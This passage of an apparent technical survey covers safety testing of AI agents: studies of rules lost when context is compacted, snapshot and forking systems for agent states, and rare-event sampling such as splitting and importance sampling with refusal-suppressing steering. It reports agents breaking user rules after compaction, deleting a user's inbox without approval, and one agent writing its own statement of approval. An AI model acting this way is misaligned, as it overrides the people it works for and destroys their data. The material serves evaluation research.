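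Part of the loss in the chat setting may come from how the researchers built the histories, since a rule from the first of 128 joined conversations might look like part of a finished request. To test more natural rules, the researchers collected 126 constraints from real GitHub issues, along with the coding runs in which agents had worked on those issues. No summarizer kept more than 28.6% of these constraints, so joining unrelated conversations can't explain all of the loss.

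That is still far below the 81% in SWE-chat. The summarizers in the GitHub test were open models or simple methods such as keeping the last five turns, whereas the SWE-chat sessions came from Claude Code. Stronger models probably explain some of the gap, but the two studies also selected their constraints differently.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested whether agents break rules that are lost when their context is compacted into a summary. In one of nine tasks, the history contains a rule against emailing anyone outside the company, followed by ordinary work and a request to email an outside lawyer. Software checks the agent's action, so the result doesn't depend on a grader's opinion. Seven models never broke a rule when they could read the full history. They broke a rule in 30% of runs after one compaction, and in 47% of runs when they had never seen the rule.

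Whether agents broke the rule depended heavily on whether the summary kept it. Three graders voted on whether 81 of the summaries had kept the rule. Agents broke it after 40% of the 63 summaries that had lost it and after none of the 18 that had kept it. GLM-5.1 broke no rules after compaction, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 each broke them in 59% of runs, but each model's rate comes from only 27 runs.

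Compaction raised violations most for company rules such as a spending limit, by 50 percentage points. Violations rose by only 6 points for rules against things that models tend to refuse anyway, such as reading a secret key. In a test with three models, violations rose by 50 points if the user had stated the rule in the conversation, but didn't rise if the rule was in a system prompt that the harness preserved.

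Chen also had one model continue from another's summary. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of runs that continued from its own summaries and 53% of runs that continued from DeepSeek's. Chen concludes that the summarizer drives the failure, but the agent matters too. Given DeepSeek's summaries, Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke the rules 33% of the time and DeepSeek 93%. A tester therefore needs to use the same summarizer and agent as the product.

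These rates partly reflect how Chen built the test. The histories were only a few thousand tokens long, and the summarizer had a tight word limit. As that limit dropped from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%. Each test also ended with a request to do the forbidden thing, which may be rare in real use. Outsiders who can place text in an agent's context can also deliberately make its summaries omit rules.

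### From a lost rule to a broken one

Salle and colleagues found much weaker evidence that losing a rule leads to breaking it. On ProgramBench, agents broke a rule before the next compaction in 0.6% of cases where the summary dropped it and 0.3% where the summary kept it. In the SWE-chat sessions, agents broke 7 of the 24 dropped rules that came up again (29%) and 26 of the 137 kept ones (19%). Both differences could be due to chance.

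The main text of *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* says that cheating began before the first compaction, but the appendix shows that this was mostly true of Opus 4.6. The two GPT models usually broke their first rule after a compaction. This doesn't show that compaction caused the violation, because the GPT models' summaries dropped most rules nearly every time.

The additional violations from compaction are roughly

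P(rule dropped) × P(rule comes up again) × [P(broken | dropped) − P(broken | kept)].

In SWE-chat, summaries dropped 19% of the constraints, about half of the dropped ones came up again, and the difference in violations was 10 points. If that difference is real, multiplying the three figures gives about one additional broken constraint for every hundred that users gave. The rate of additional violations was much higher in Chen's tests, because the rule always came up again and agents never broke a rule that the summary had kept.

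Wang and colleagues built another such test after reading about an incident with OpenClaw. In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, posted on X that she had told her OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting and then watched it quickly delete her inbox. Wang and colleagues cite her post and a Business Insider article, and write that the agent reportedly began deleting after her large inbox triggered a compaction.

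This is a case report based on one user's account. Without the summary, nobody can tell whether the compaction removed her instruction or the agent ignored it.

In the experiment, gpt-oss-120b reviewed an inbox of 460 emails and suggested which to delete, under an instruction not to act until told to. The harness compacted the context when it exceeded 100,000 tokens. A script then told the agent to continue, without approving any deletions. The researchers ran this 20 times up to the compaction and continued each run five times, with differently worded messages.

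No agent deleted anything before the compaction, but afterwards the agent deleted email without approval in 30 of the 100 continuations. The summary had lost the instruction in 75 continuations, and the agent deleted email in 28 of those (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it (8%). Here the formula gives 0.75 × 1 × 0.29, or about 22 percentage points. The experiment supports compaction as a plausible cause of the OpenClaw incident but can't confirm it. The 100 continuations share only 20 summaries, so the percentages are less certain than they would be with 100 independent runs.

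Agents can also break old rules without any compaction. In the tool-use histories, Wang and colleagues followed each rule with a question that had two answers, one that obeyed the rule and one that broke it. The model, gpt-oss-120b, chose the obedient answer 46% of the time if it had never seen the rule, 65% with the rule in the full history, 58% with its own summary (using the Anthropic prompt), and 98% with the rule repeated after the summary. Compaction lowered compliance by only about 7 points, and even with the full history, the model followed an old rule much less often than one it had just seen. Without an uncompacted control, a tester would attribute both effects to the summary.

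### Tested remedies

Wang and colleagues tried the easiest change, adding a sentence to the summarizing prompt asking the summarizer to preserve every user constraint that should still apply. In the chat setting, this raised retention from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, so the summaries still lost most constraints.

Keeping the rules in a separate list worked much better. A small model reads each user message as it arrives, extracts any lasting rule and adds it to the list, which the harness places after the summary at each compaction. The list kept 90–95% of the rules across the three settings, and compliance rose from about 54% to 93–96%. Some of this gain probably comes from putting the rules close to the next request. The small model is prompted only to find new rules, so a rule the user later withdraws might stay on the list.

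Repeating a rule doesn't guarantee that an agent will follow it. In the inbox experiment, Wang and colleagues repeated the instruction after the compaction, but agents still deleted email in 13 of 100 continuations. One agent wrote its own statement of approval, and another asked for confirmation while it was already deleting email.

Chen tested a similar remedy called constraint pinning, in which the harness keeps the exact wording of a rule outside the summary and reinserts it after every compaction. The pinned text was about 47 tokens long, and violations fell to zero for all seven models. In a test with three models, agents with pinned rules completed 99% of permitted requests, compared with 90% when the rule was in the uncompacted history, so pinning didn't make them overcautious. However, pinning works only for rules that the harness can identify and quote, and forged instructions could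 sometimes override pinned rules.

Slipstream, the system that Chen, Pan and colleagues built, instead looks for errors in the summary. While one process writes the summary, the agent continues from the original context. A grader then checks whether the summary contains the plans and facts that the agent relied on in those next few steps, and has it repaired if not. In one real run, the task was to remove calls to a function from one file and keep them in another, but the summary's instruction was to remove the function everywhere. In about 90% of the failures, though, the summary left something out.

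Slipstream raised task success by 1.3 to 8.8 percentage points over ordinary compaction in tests with two open models on coding and web research. Running the summarizer in parallel without Slipstream's check gave almost none of this gain in the coding tests where the researchers tried it. The check covers only two to four steps of the agent's work on average, so it could still miss the loss of a rule that doesn't matter until the next day.

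A product that uses a separate list or pinned rules adds text to the context after each compaction. A tester who builds the late state by hand has to include that text, or the test may produce failures that the product would have prevented.

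## Measurements of saving and forking agent states

A tester who saves an actual run doesn't have to guess what the harness would have put after a summary, because the saved context already contains it. Starting several continuations from the same snapshot also avoids rerunning the early turns. This can save a lot of computation, but because the continuations share those turns, they usually provide less information than the same number of separate runs.

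### What a snapshot has to contain

*Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* describes DIVERT, a method for testing customer-service agents that takes a snapshot before every message from a simulated customer. Each snapshot holds the dialogue, the simulated customer's context, the agent's scratchpad (its notes and intermediate reasoning), and the database that the agent's tools read and change. It also records the task, whose turn it is, the number of steps and errors so far, and the random seed, which determines the software's random choices.

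Leaving out part of the saved state can change what happens next. For example, a simulated customer without its own context might ask again for something it has already received. If the seed also controls how the model picks its tokens, a fork that restores the seed and changes nothing else may repeat the original run. DIVERT avoids this by changing the customer's message. A tester who wants fifty different continuations of an unchanged state should give each one a new seed.

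An agent that works on a computer also leaves behind files and running processes that depend on one another. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has a Python process connected to a database and tries out different table designs. If a fork copies only the database, the Python process still holds a description of the old tables. If it copies only the process, one fork's changes to the database appear in the others.

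When a tester forks a run, the agent's context must come from the same moment as its files. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen et al., 2026) describes a system that lets agents undo their mistakes. When it restores an earlier state, it leaves the agent's context unchanged and adds a note about what the agent has already tried. This helps the agent avoid repeating an error, but an agent forked this way for a test would have already read about what happened after the fork point.

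### How restoring and forking work

Copying the whole computer after every step would be slow and mostly wasteful. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured coding agents searching for bug fixes and found that one step changed, on average, 12.2% of the process memory and about 0.005% of the files. Many checkpointing systems therefore use copy-on-write, in which the saved and running versions share data and the system copies a part only when one of them changes it.

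DeltaBox stores files in stacked layers. At a checkpoint, it freezes the layer the agent has been writing to and puts an empty one on top. When the agent edits an old file, the changed blocks go into the new layer. To restore a checkpoint, the system switches back to the layers that existed at that point. Fifty forks can share one frozen copy of a project, each with its own layer for changes.

Processes are harder to save because their state is in memory. CRIU, a Linux tool, writes a process's memory, open files and other details to disk and later rebuilds the process from them. An operating system can also duplicate a running process, and the copy shares the original's memory until one of them writes to it. DeltaBox keeps such a duplicate frozen at each checkpoint and restores the checkpoint by duplicating the frozen process. Frozen processes take up memory and may have to be discarded,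 so DeltaBox also saves a CRIU copy that it can restore from instead.

Dong and colleagues compared several systems on the same coding workload. The table shows the average time each took to save and restore a state.

| Method | Save | Restore |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the original files, then rerun the agent's commands | 0.31 s | 14.2 s |
| Copy the files and save the processes with CRIU | 0.57 s | 0.61 s |
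| CubeSandbox, which saves a whole virtual machine | 0.84 s | 0.64 s |
| E2B, which also saves a whole virtual machine | 1.07 s | 0.42 s |
| DeltaBox | 0.011 s | 0.002 s |

Other groups report smaller gains on different workloads. Ang and colleagues saved 1 GB of memory and files in 1.46 seconds, while Podman, a common container program, took 8.84 seconds using CRIU. Saving only the files took 66 milliseconds regardless of their size. Guo and colleagues took snapshots ten times faster than a system that made full copies. Their state management added 1–3% to the time agents needed for administration tasks.

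Millisecond restores matter most for search and training methods that return to earlier states thousands of times. A tester whose continuations each take minutes of model time would hardly notice the difference between 0.002 and 0.42 seconds. The difference between restoring and replaying matters more because replay gets slower as the run gets longer. In *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out*, Chai, Kong and colleagues (2026) trained agents that operate software through its screen. Restoring a checkpoint took about 3 seconds in both of their environments, while replaying ten steps took 15.7 seconds in one and 11.3 in the other. At those speeds, replaying 190 steps would take roughly four to five minutes, and it could end in a different state because animations and loading times vary.

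### How a restored state can differ from the original

Chai and colleagues close a program's network connections when they restore it, and each fork then opens new ones. This could cause a download to fail that wasn't interrupted in the original run. To look for such problems, they compare the screen and the task's score before and after restoring. They warn that passing these checks doesn't prove that the two states are equivalent, or guarantee that they will develop the same way when background events or outside services are involved.

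Some differences come from what each system saves. DeltaBox saves the files in the task's code repository, but its forks share the files outside it. If an agent changes a shared system file, the change may appear in the other forks.

*SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) saves all the files on the machine after every turn, but not its memory. Restoring the files and the matching context is enough because the harness doesn't allow background processes, so no program the agent started is still running when the turn ends. However, this means the method can't test behavior that depends on leaving a program running, such as a web server, while the agent works on something else.

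Databases can also limit the number of forks. Ang and colleagues tested five databases on tasks that repeatedly copy, change and compare data, and none completed the whole benchmark. In a search with 1,000 steps, Neon completed only 3% because it limits the number of simultaneous branches. DoltgreSQL completed 17% in two hours, as reads became slower with each new branch. Fifty forks are a much lighter load, but a tester who snapshots every turn of many runs could reach similar limits. Snapshots usually don't include services run by other companies, such as an email provider.

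### What forking saves

Suppose a tester wants fifty examples of how an agent behaves in the last 10 turns of a 200-turn run, and the agent generates 500 tokens per turn. Fifty full runs generate

50 × 200 × 500 = 5,000,000 tokens.

The tester could instead run the agent once to turn 190, save it, and continue from there fifty times:

190 × 500 + 50 × 10 × 500 = 345,000 tokens.

This is about 14 times fewer. The reduction is smaller for tokens read, because the harness sends the whole context to the model at every turn and each fork starts with a context of 95,000 tokens. If the context contains only the agent's own output, fifty full runs read about 498 million tokens and the forked version reads about 58 million, which is about 9 times fewer.

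Reading text can account for most of the cost. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* lists prices for Claude Opus of $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million generated. At these prices, without any discount for repeated text, the full runs would cost about $2,600 and the forked version about $300. All but $9 of the forked version's cost would be for reading.

Providers lower this cost within any single run by reusing computation on repeated text. Forks can also reuse computation from one another because they start with exactly the same text, whereas separate runs soon diverge. In DIVERT's tests, identical openings made up 35–58% of tokens in forks, compared with 0.5–0.6% in separate runs. The paper didn't measure how much computation this saves in practice.

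Forking may not save time at first. A tester who can run fifty agents in parallel has to wait for 200 turns either way, because the shared part has to run once. Forking saves time later, for example when the tester changes a safeguard and tests the same late state again.

### Why fifty forks can be worth two runs

The part of a run that its forks share is called the trunk. If the agent misreads the user's request at turn 30 of the trunk, fifty continuations forked after that point will all inherit the misreading, and most may fail because of it. Fifty continuations of another trunk without the error might all succeed. A tester with only one trunk can't tell which result is typical.

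The size of the problem depends on ρ, the correlation between the outcomes of two forks from the same trunk. It is 0 if the trunk makes no difference to the outcome, and 1 if forks from the same trunk always end the same way. For estimating the overall failure rate, n forks from one trunk carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent runs. With fifty forks and a correlation of 0.5, this is 50 / 25.5, or about two. Adding more forks barely helps, since the value can never exceed 1/ρ, which is also two. The forked version in the example generated 345,000 tokens, while two full runs would have generated only 200,000 and provided the same information.

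Using several trunks with a few forks each is usually better. A standard result from survey sampling gives the most efficient number of forks per trunk:

n = √[(cost of a trunk / cost of a fork) × (1 − ρ) / ρ].

In the example, a trunk generates 95,000 tokens and a fork 5,000, so the cost ratio is 19. The table gives the results for three correlations, counting only generated tokens.

| Correlation within a trunk | Independent runs that fifty forks are worth | Most efficient number of forks per trunk | Information per token at that number, relative to full runs |
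|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 14.5 | 19 | 5.3 times |
| 0.2 | 4.6 | 9 | 2.5 times |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 4 | 1.4 times |

Counting the tokens read as well would lower the most efficient number of forks, because each fork has to read the long trunk.

The tester can estimate the correlation by forking several trunks and measuring how much the failure rate varies between them. Results from SPROUT suggest that the correlation can be high. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna 113 long coding tasks. It solved 42.5% of them in one attempt and 68.1% in at least one of four independent attempts. When they instead forked each failed attempt about three times from a chosen checkpoint, without advice on what to change, the share of solved tasks reached only 49.6%. The number of forks per failed attempt was roughly the same as the number of extra attempts in the independent condition.

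The failed attempts had probably often gone wrong before the checkpoint, so the forks inherited the error. With advice based on the failed tests, forking solved 85.8% of the tasks. Even with this advice, going from 4 to 32 forks of the same attempt in a single round raised the share of solved tasks only from 75.2% to 77.9% and more than tripled the tokens used. The advice makes it impossible to calculate a correlation from these figures.

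The correlation matters only for questions about runs in general. If the tester wants to know how often the agent fails from one particular saved state c, which is P(fail | c) in the earlier notation, the fifty forks are fifty independent samples.

### Using forks to find failures

DIVERT uses forks to look for failures. It first runs a set of ordinary conversations between the agent and the simulated customer, then repeats these steps:

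1. It takes one of the finished conversations, going through them in turn.
2. A model reads the conversation and picks the customer message that would change the agent's behavior most if the customer had said something else.
3. A model writes three alternative messages that fit the customer's purpose.
4. The software keeps the alternative whose meaning is least similar to the original message.
5. It restores the snapshot from just before that message, inserts the new one and lets the conversation run to the end. The result joins the set, so DIVERT can fork it later.

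In one example, a customer wants to cancel a flight but the agent can't confirm that they have insurance. In the original conversation, the agent escalates the case without canceling. In the fork, the customer supplies an insurance confirmation number, and the agent cancels the reservation even though the airline's records show no insurance.

The researchers tested DIVERT on airline, retail and telecom tasks, with GPT-OSS-120B as both the agent and the simulated customer. Each task had 12 conversations, either 12 full runs or 8 full runs and 4 forks. The table shows the results, averaged over the three domains, after the researchers added each part of the method in turn.

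| Method | Failures per 100,000 agent tokens | Tasks with at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 12 full runs | 13.6 | 78 |
| 8 full runs and 4 forks, with ordinary customer replies | 15.1 | 75 |
| The same, with rewritten replies | 15.8 | 80 |
| The same, keeping the least similar reply (DIVERT) | 16.2 | 81 |

DIVERT found 19% more failures per token than full runs did, but it found failures in only three more tasks. More than half of the efficiency gain came from forking alone, which avoids generating the early turns again. Forks with ordinary replies found failures in fewer tasks than full runs did, as one would expect if forks tend to repeat the outcome of the run they branch from. Rewriting the customer's message more than offset this loss in coverage.

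The saving per conversation was modest because the conversations were short. In the airline domain, an average full run contained about 4,070 agent tokens, and a fork generated about 20% fewer. Forking near the end of a 200-turn run would save much more. The agent failed in more than half of the ordinary airline conversations, so the experiment doesn't show whether DIVERT can find failures that almost never occur in ordinary runs. The simulated customer may have caused some of the failures. A grader judged that 28% of the customer's original messages and 25% of the rewritten ones didn't pursue the purpose of the task.

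The share of DIVERT's forks that fail doesn't estimate how often the agent fails in use, because DIVERT chooses where to fork and which message to send based on their effect on the agent. Correcting for this would require knowing how likely real customers are to send each message at each point, which DIVERT doesn't calculate. Splitting algorithms also continue runs from saved states, but they keep track of the probabilities when choosing forks, so they can estimate how rare a failure is.

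## Sampling methods for rare dangerous states

A failure that occurs in one run out of 10,000 would happen about 100 times a day in a product that completes a million runs a day. A tester who starts 1,000 ordinary runs has a 90% chance of seeing no failures, and that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%. Physicists and engineers have long used sampling methods that estimate the probability of rare events without waiting for them to happen, and researchers have recently adapted several of these methods to language models.

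### The cost of plain sampling

In plain sampling, the tester starts n independent runs and reports the share that fail. If each run fails with probability p, the relative error of the estimate (its standard deviation divided by p) is

√[(1 − p) / (np)].

For small p, the relative error is about one divided by the square root of the expected number of failures, so an error of 10% takes about 100 failures. If the failure probability is 1 in 10,000, getting 100 failures takes about a million runs. In the earlier forking example, a full run of 200 turns cost about $52 at list prices, so a million runs would cost about $52 million. Replaying deployment records has the same limit.

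### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the tester draws runs from a different system, called the proposal, in which failures are common, and then corrects for the difference. The proposal might be the same model, altered to make it less safe. Let P(x) be the probability that the original system produces a run x, Q(x) the probability that the proposal produces it, and f(x) equal 1 if the run fails and 0 otherwise. Then

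p = Σ P(x) f(x) = Σ Q(x) × [P(x) / Q(x)] × f(x).

The last expression is an average over runs drawn from the proposal, in which each failure counts as P(x)/Q(x) instead of 1. This ratio is the run's likelihood ratio, or weight. The proposal must give some probability to every failure the original system can produce, or the estimate will leave some of them out.

Suppose the altered model fails half the time, and each of its failures is 5,000 times as likely as under the original. A thousand runs produce about 500 failures, each with a weight of 1/5,000. The weights add up to about 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 runs gives an estimated failure rate of 1 in 10,000 for the original model. The relative error is about 3%, compared with about 316% for 1,000 runs of the original.

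This works so well because every failure has the same weight. In practice the weights differ, and they differ more as runs get longer, because the weight of a run is a product over its tokens:

P(x) / Q(x) = Π P(token | text so far) / Q(token | text so far).

User messages and tool results cancel out of the weight if they come from the same source in both systems, but the model's own tokens don't. Suppose the squared ratio at each token averages 1.01 under the proposal, independently of the other tokens. After T tokens, the average squared weight is 1.01ᵀ, and n runs carry about as much information as n / 1.01ᵀ equally weighted runs. For a thousand runs, that is about 370 after 100 tokens, 7 after 500 tokens and less than one after 1,000. By then most of the weights are close to zero, and the estimate depends on whether one of the few runs with a very large weight is sampled. An agent can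 write 100,000 tokens in a run, so a proposal for agents has to behave exactly like the original model nearly all the time.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting uses the original system throughout and spends more of the effort on runs that are approaching failure. The tester chooses a series of levels that a run passes on the way. For an agent that might delete a company's database without permission, the levels could be:

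1. The agent finds that it doesn't have access to the database.
2. It searches the computer for someone else's password.
3. It logs in with that password.
4. It deletes the data.

If every failure passes through all the levels in order, its probability is a product of larger ones:

p = P(L₁) × P(L₂ | L₁) × P(L₃ | L₂) × P(L₄ | L₃).

The tester starts 1,000 runs and saves a snapshot of each one when it reaches level 1. If 100 of them get there, the first fraction is 0.1. The tester then starts 1,000 continuations from those snapshots, ten from each, and counts how many reach level 2. Repeating this for the remaining levels and multiplying the four fractions gives an estimate of the probability that a run reaches the last level.

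If the 1,000 runs at each level were independent of one another and of the other levels, the squared relative errors of the fractions would roughly add up. With a probability of 0.1 at every level, the total is

4 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 1,000) = 0.036,

and its square root is a relative error of about 19%. The same 4,000 runs started from the beginning would give

√[0.9999 / (4,000 × 0.0001)] = 1.58,

or about 158%, and two times out of three they would contain no failure at all. Plain sampling would need about 278,000 runs to match the 19%. The exact number of levels isn't critical. Two levels at 0.01 with 2,000 runs each give an error of about 32%, and eight levels with 500 runs each give about 19% again.

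The 19% figure assumes independent continuations, but continuations from the same snapshot tend to end in similar ways. With ten continuations per snapshot, 1,000 continuations are equivalent to about 360 independent ones under the correlation formula for forks if the correlation is 0.2, and to about 180 if it is 0.5. The relative error rises to roughly 29% and 40%, respectively. These figures are still optimistic because they ignore the influence an early ancestor can have on several later levels.

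### Rare tokens in small models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested estimation methods against known probabilities. They gave three tiny models, with one, two and four layers, random sequences of tokens from eight sources, such as hexadecimal characters or Spanish text. The rare event was a particular token becoming the model's top choice for the next token. They measured the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs, then chose 256 tokens per model and source with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could make only about 65,000 model calls, so plain sampling would usually have missed the event.

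Two of the methods used importance sampling, sampling more often from inputs likely to produce the target token. The other two extrapolated from ordinary inputs. One split each of the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) into a part that pushes toward the target token and a remainder. It then recombined parts from different inputs as though they were independent, which turned 65,000 samples into about four billion synthetic ones. The last method fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

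Importance sampling did best, followed by the recombination method, while the bell curve was barely better than guessing the same number every time. Wu and Hilton still see a case for extrapolation, because importance sampling has to find an input that causes the event. In their example, a model computes a cryptographic hash, which turns an input into a scrambled code. Finding an input that produces a given code is infeasible, but estimating the code's probability is easy because the codes behave as though they were random.

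*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, July 2026) tests splitting on the same models and probabilities. The method splits activations instead of texts and scores each activation by how far the target token is ahead of or behind its strongest rival. At each level, it discards low-scoring activations, copies the rest and makes small random changes to the copies. Because the models are deterministic, unchanged copies would give the same results as their originals. A distribution fitted to real activations keeps the changed copies plausible.

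Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, and recombination's estimates were too high, especially for those tokens. Splitting was closest to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from token to token. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, splitting did better than recombination on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly the same on the two-layer model. Recombination did better when underestimates counted much more.

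Importance sampling probably did worse here than in the original study because Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates with a curve fitted to the known probabilities, which hid estimates of zero. A tester can't make that adjustment when the probability is unknown. The known probabilities are also uncertain at the low end. A one-in-a-billion event occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion samples, which gives a relative error of about 48%. Splitting activations may also count activations that don't correspond to any text.

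### Rare harmful replies

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, asked each of five open chat models 313 harmful questions 10,000 times and had a classifier judge the whole replies. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it gave harmful replies to 1.6% of the questions. Over 10,000 randomly sampled replies per question, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

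Angell and colleagues use the original model as their importance-sampling proposal, with a vector added to its activations to make it less likely to refuse. To control the importance weights, they blend the proposal's token probabilities with the original model's and switch back to the original after a set number of tokens, so the probability ratio for every later token is 1. They chose the settings with an automatic search on a tenth of the questions. With 1,000 samples per question, the estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 plain samples. Across their tests, which also covered sycophancy and made-up facts, they report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling.

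This comparison can't confirm the smallest estimates. Ten thousand plain samples give little information about probabilities far below 1 in 10,000, and the researchers left out questions for which plain sampling found no harmful reply. The study had no way to check one of its estimates for Phi-4, five in a trillion. The method also needs access to the model's activations, which companies don't give outsiders for their commercial models.

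The researchers then had another model reword each question 25 times without trying to trick the model under test. For a question about spreading xenophobia, one rewording raised Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful reply from about one in a million to 19%. A precise estimate for one text can therefore be far from the rate for other texts with the same meaning. This matters when a tester writes a single history to represent many.

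### Weighted ensembles

A weighted ensemble applies splitting while the model is still writing. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, borrowed the method from simulations of molecules. The software starts many partial replies, each with an equal share of a total weight of 1. At intervals, it sorts them into bins by how likely they seem to end in failure, then copies some and drops others until every bin holds about the same number. The replies left in each bin share its original total weight equally.

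Suppose that 990 of 1,000 partial replies look harmless and 10 look worrying. After this step, there are 500 of each, but each harmless reply has a weight of 0.00198 and each worrying one has a weight of 0.00002. The estimated failure rate is the total weight of the replies that end in failure. Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is correct on average no matter how the software sorts the replies. Poor sorting makes the estimate noisier, sometimes noisier than plain sampling.

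In one test, a small model continued a children's story about a girl who finds an old cabinet, and the rare event was a continuation that a classifier rated as toxic. About a million plain samples gave a reference probability of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. The researchers then ran each method 40 times, with 14,336 samples per run. The table compares some of the methods with the results expected from plain sampling with the same number of samples, calculated from the reference probability. Estimates and standard deviations are in units of 10⁻⁵.

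| Method | Average estimate | Standard deviation of one estimate | Estimates of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling (calculated) | 1.24 | 2.9 | 84% |
| Weighted ensemble, random bins | 2.14 | 7.0 | 91% |
| Weighted ensemble, bins based on toxicity so far | 1.86 | 4.8 | 6% |
| Weighted ensemble, bins based on activations, then toxicity | 1.29 | 2.0 | 3% |
| Importance sampling with a steered model | 1.67 | 3.7 | 11% |

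The best weighted ensemble needed about half as many samples as plain sampling for the same precision, a far smaller gain than in the ideal example. The standard deviation of a single estimate was larger than the probability itself. The ensemble's average estimate was within about 4% of the reference, but the reference rests on only about 13 toxic stories and is uncertain by about 28%. The most important result for choosing a score is that sorting stories by how toxic they already were did worse than plain sampling. Stories that turn toxic usually begin like any other, so this score carries little information early on. The model's activations seem to contain some earlier signs that a story will turn toxic.

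In the last row, the estimates from Angell and colleagues' importance-sampling method varied more than plain sampling's would have. This doesn't contradict their results, which came from other models and events, but it shows that the method's advantage over plain sampling depends on how well the proposal distribution suits the task.

On harmful questions to Llama-3.1-8B, the weighted ensemble helped only with the rarest of the three reported kinds, questions about illegal goods. For these, 10,000 plain samples put the probability at 0.25%. Weighted-ensemble estimates from 1,024 samples averaged 0.31% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.07 percentage points, compared with about 0.16 for plain sampling with the same number of samples. For the other two kinds, with probabilities of 2.6% and 3.8%, the weighted-ensemble estimates varied at least as much as plain sampling's would have.

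Weighted ensembles have a clear advantage if the definition of failure changes later. In another story test, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which made the event almost seven times as common. Rescoring the same stories with the activation-based ensembles gave average estimates within about 2% of the new reference value. The importance sampling estimate was 58% too low because its proposal distribution had concentrated on the original, narrower kind of failure. A tester who collects late agent states could benefit in the same way when a new concern arises.

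### Splitting over prompts

Splitting can also search over what the model reads. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used almost the same design as the worked example to study replies of at least 20,000 tokens, which waste computation, to random strings of about 40 tokens. At each level, the software keeps the tenth of 1,000 strings that produced the longest replies. It then makes small changes to those strings to get new ones, keeping only changes that still produce replies long enough for that level. The method does not need access to the model's activations, so the researchers could test commercial models.

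They estimated a probability of 3.35 × 10⁻⁴ for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, using 3,700 calls. Plain sampling would have produced about one such reply in that many calls. They checked the method against plain sampling in four configurations, and in each the average of five estimates fell within plain sampling's 95% interval. They claim accuracy only within the range these checks cover.

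The probability also depends on which random strings count as typical. Using a different small model to generate them changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the results as a way to compare models on the same prompts, not as rates in deployment.

### Extrapolating from the worst scores

Sometimes even these methods can't reach the event of interest, and a tester has to extrapolate from less extreme cases. Jones and colleagues proposed a way to do this in 2025, in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, which predicts the worst query a product will meet after release. The tester estimates the risk of each test query, meaning the probability that it produces a harmful reply, and looks at how quickly queries become scarcer as the risk rises. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, then extends this pattern to a larger number of queries.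 If F(τ) is the share of queries with a risk of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

The difficulty is estimating F for risks that none of the test queries reached.

Estimating every query's risk by plain sampling would have taken too much computation, so Jones and colleagues used the probability of one fixed, handwritten reply as a substitute. Angell and colleagues instead used their importance-sampling estimates. From 30% of 7,725 reworded questions, they closely predicted the worst risk among the remaining 70%. This was a short extrapolation, since the second set was only a little over twice as large as the first, and rewordings of the same question probably appeared in both. A forecast for deployment might have to cover thousands of times as many queries as the test, and the bell curve in Wu and Hilton's experiment shows that a forecast can be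 badly wrong if it assumes the wrong distribution.

### From single replies to long agent runs

In principle, splitting suits agents better than importance sampling does, because its weights don't depend on the ratio between two models' probabilities at every token. At the earlier prices, four levels of 1,000 runs would cost at most about $210,000, compared with more than $14 million for plain sampling with the same precision in the ideal case.

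To get close to that saving, a tester needs a score that rises well before the failure. In the inbox experiment described earlier, the number of emails deleted would be a poor score because it stays at zero until the harm begins. A better score would be whether the summary still contains the user's instruction, since agents deleted email without approval far more often when the instruction was missing. A grader could also read the run so far and rate how close it is to failure. Mistakes in these ratings would only make a weighted ensemble less precise, but mistakes about whether a run finally failed would make the estimate wrong. No score can help with a failure that comes without any warning, such as a single mistyped command.

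The four-level method can miss failures because of how its levels are chosen. For example, it would miss a failure in which an agent that already has access to the database deletes it without looking for a password. Weighted ensembles avoid this by following some low-scoring runs to the end and counting any that fail.

The tester must also restore each state thousands of times with its files, processes and context intact, which the snapshot systems described earlier can do only in part. If a restored agent finds an expired login where the original had a working one, the later fractions apply to a different situation. Importance sampling avoids restoring anything, but it needs token probabilities from both models. For conversations with a simulated user, Angell and colleagues give a formula that computes the weight by multiplying the ratios for each of the model's turns. They didn't test it,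 and the weights would grow very large as the ratios multiply.

Finally, continuations from the same snapshot need enough randomness to differ from one another, and a model at temperature zero may not provide it. If the decisive mistake tends to come before the snapshot, as it probably did in the SPROUT coding runs, the tester has to place levels earlier. Varying the simulated user's messages adds randomness, but the estimate stays valid only if the tester draws them with their normal probabilities, which DIVERT doesn't do.

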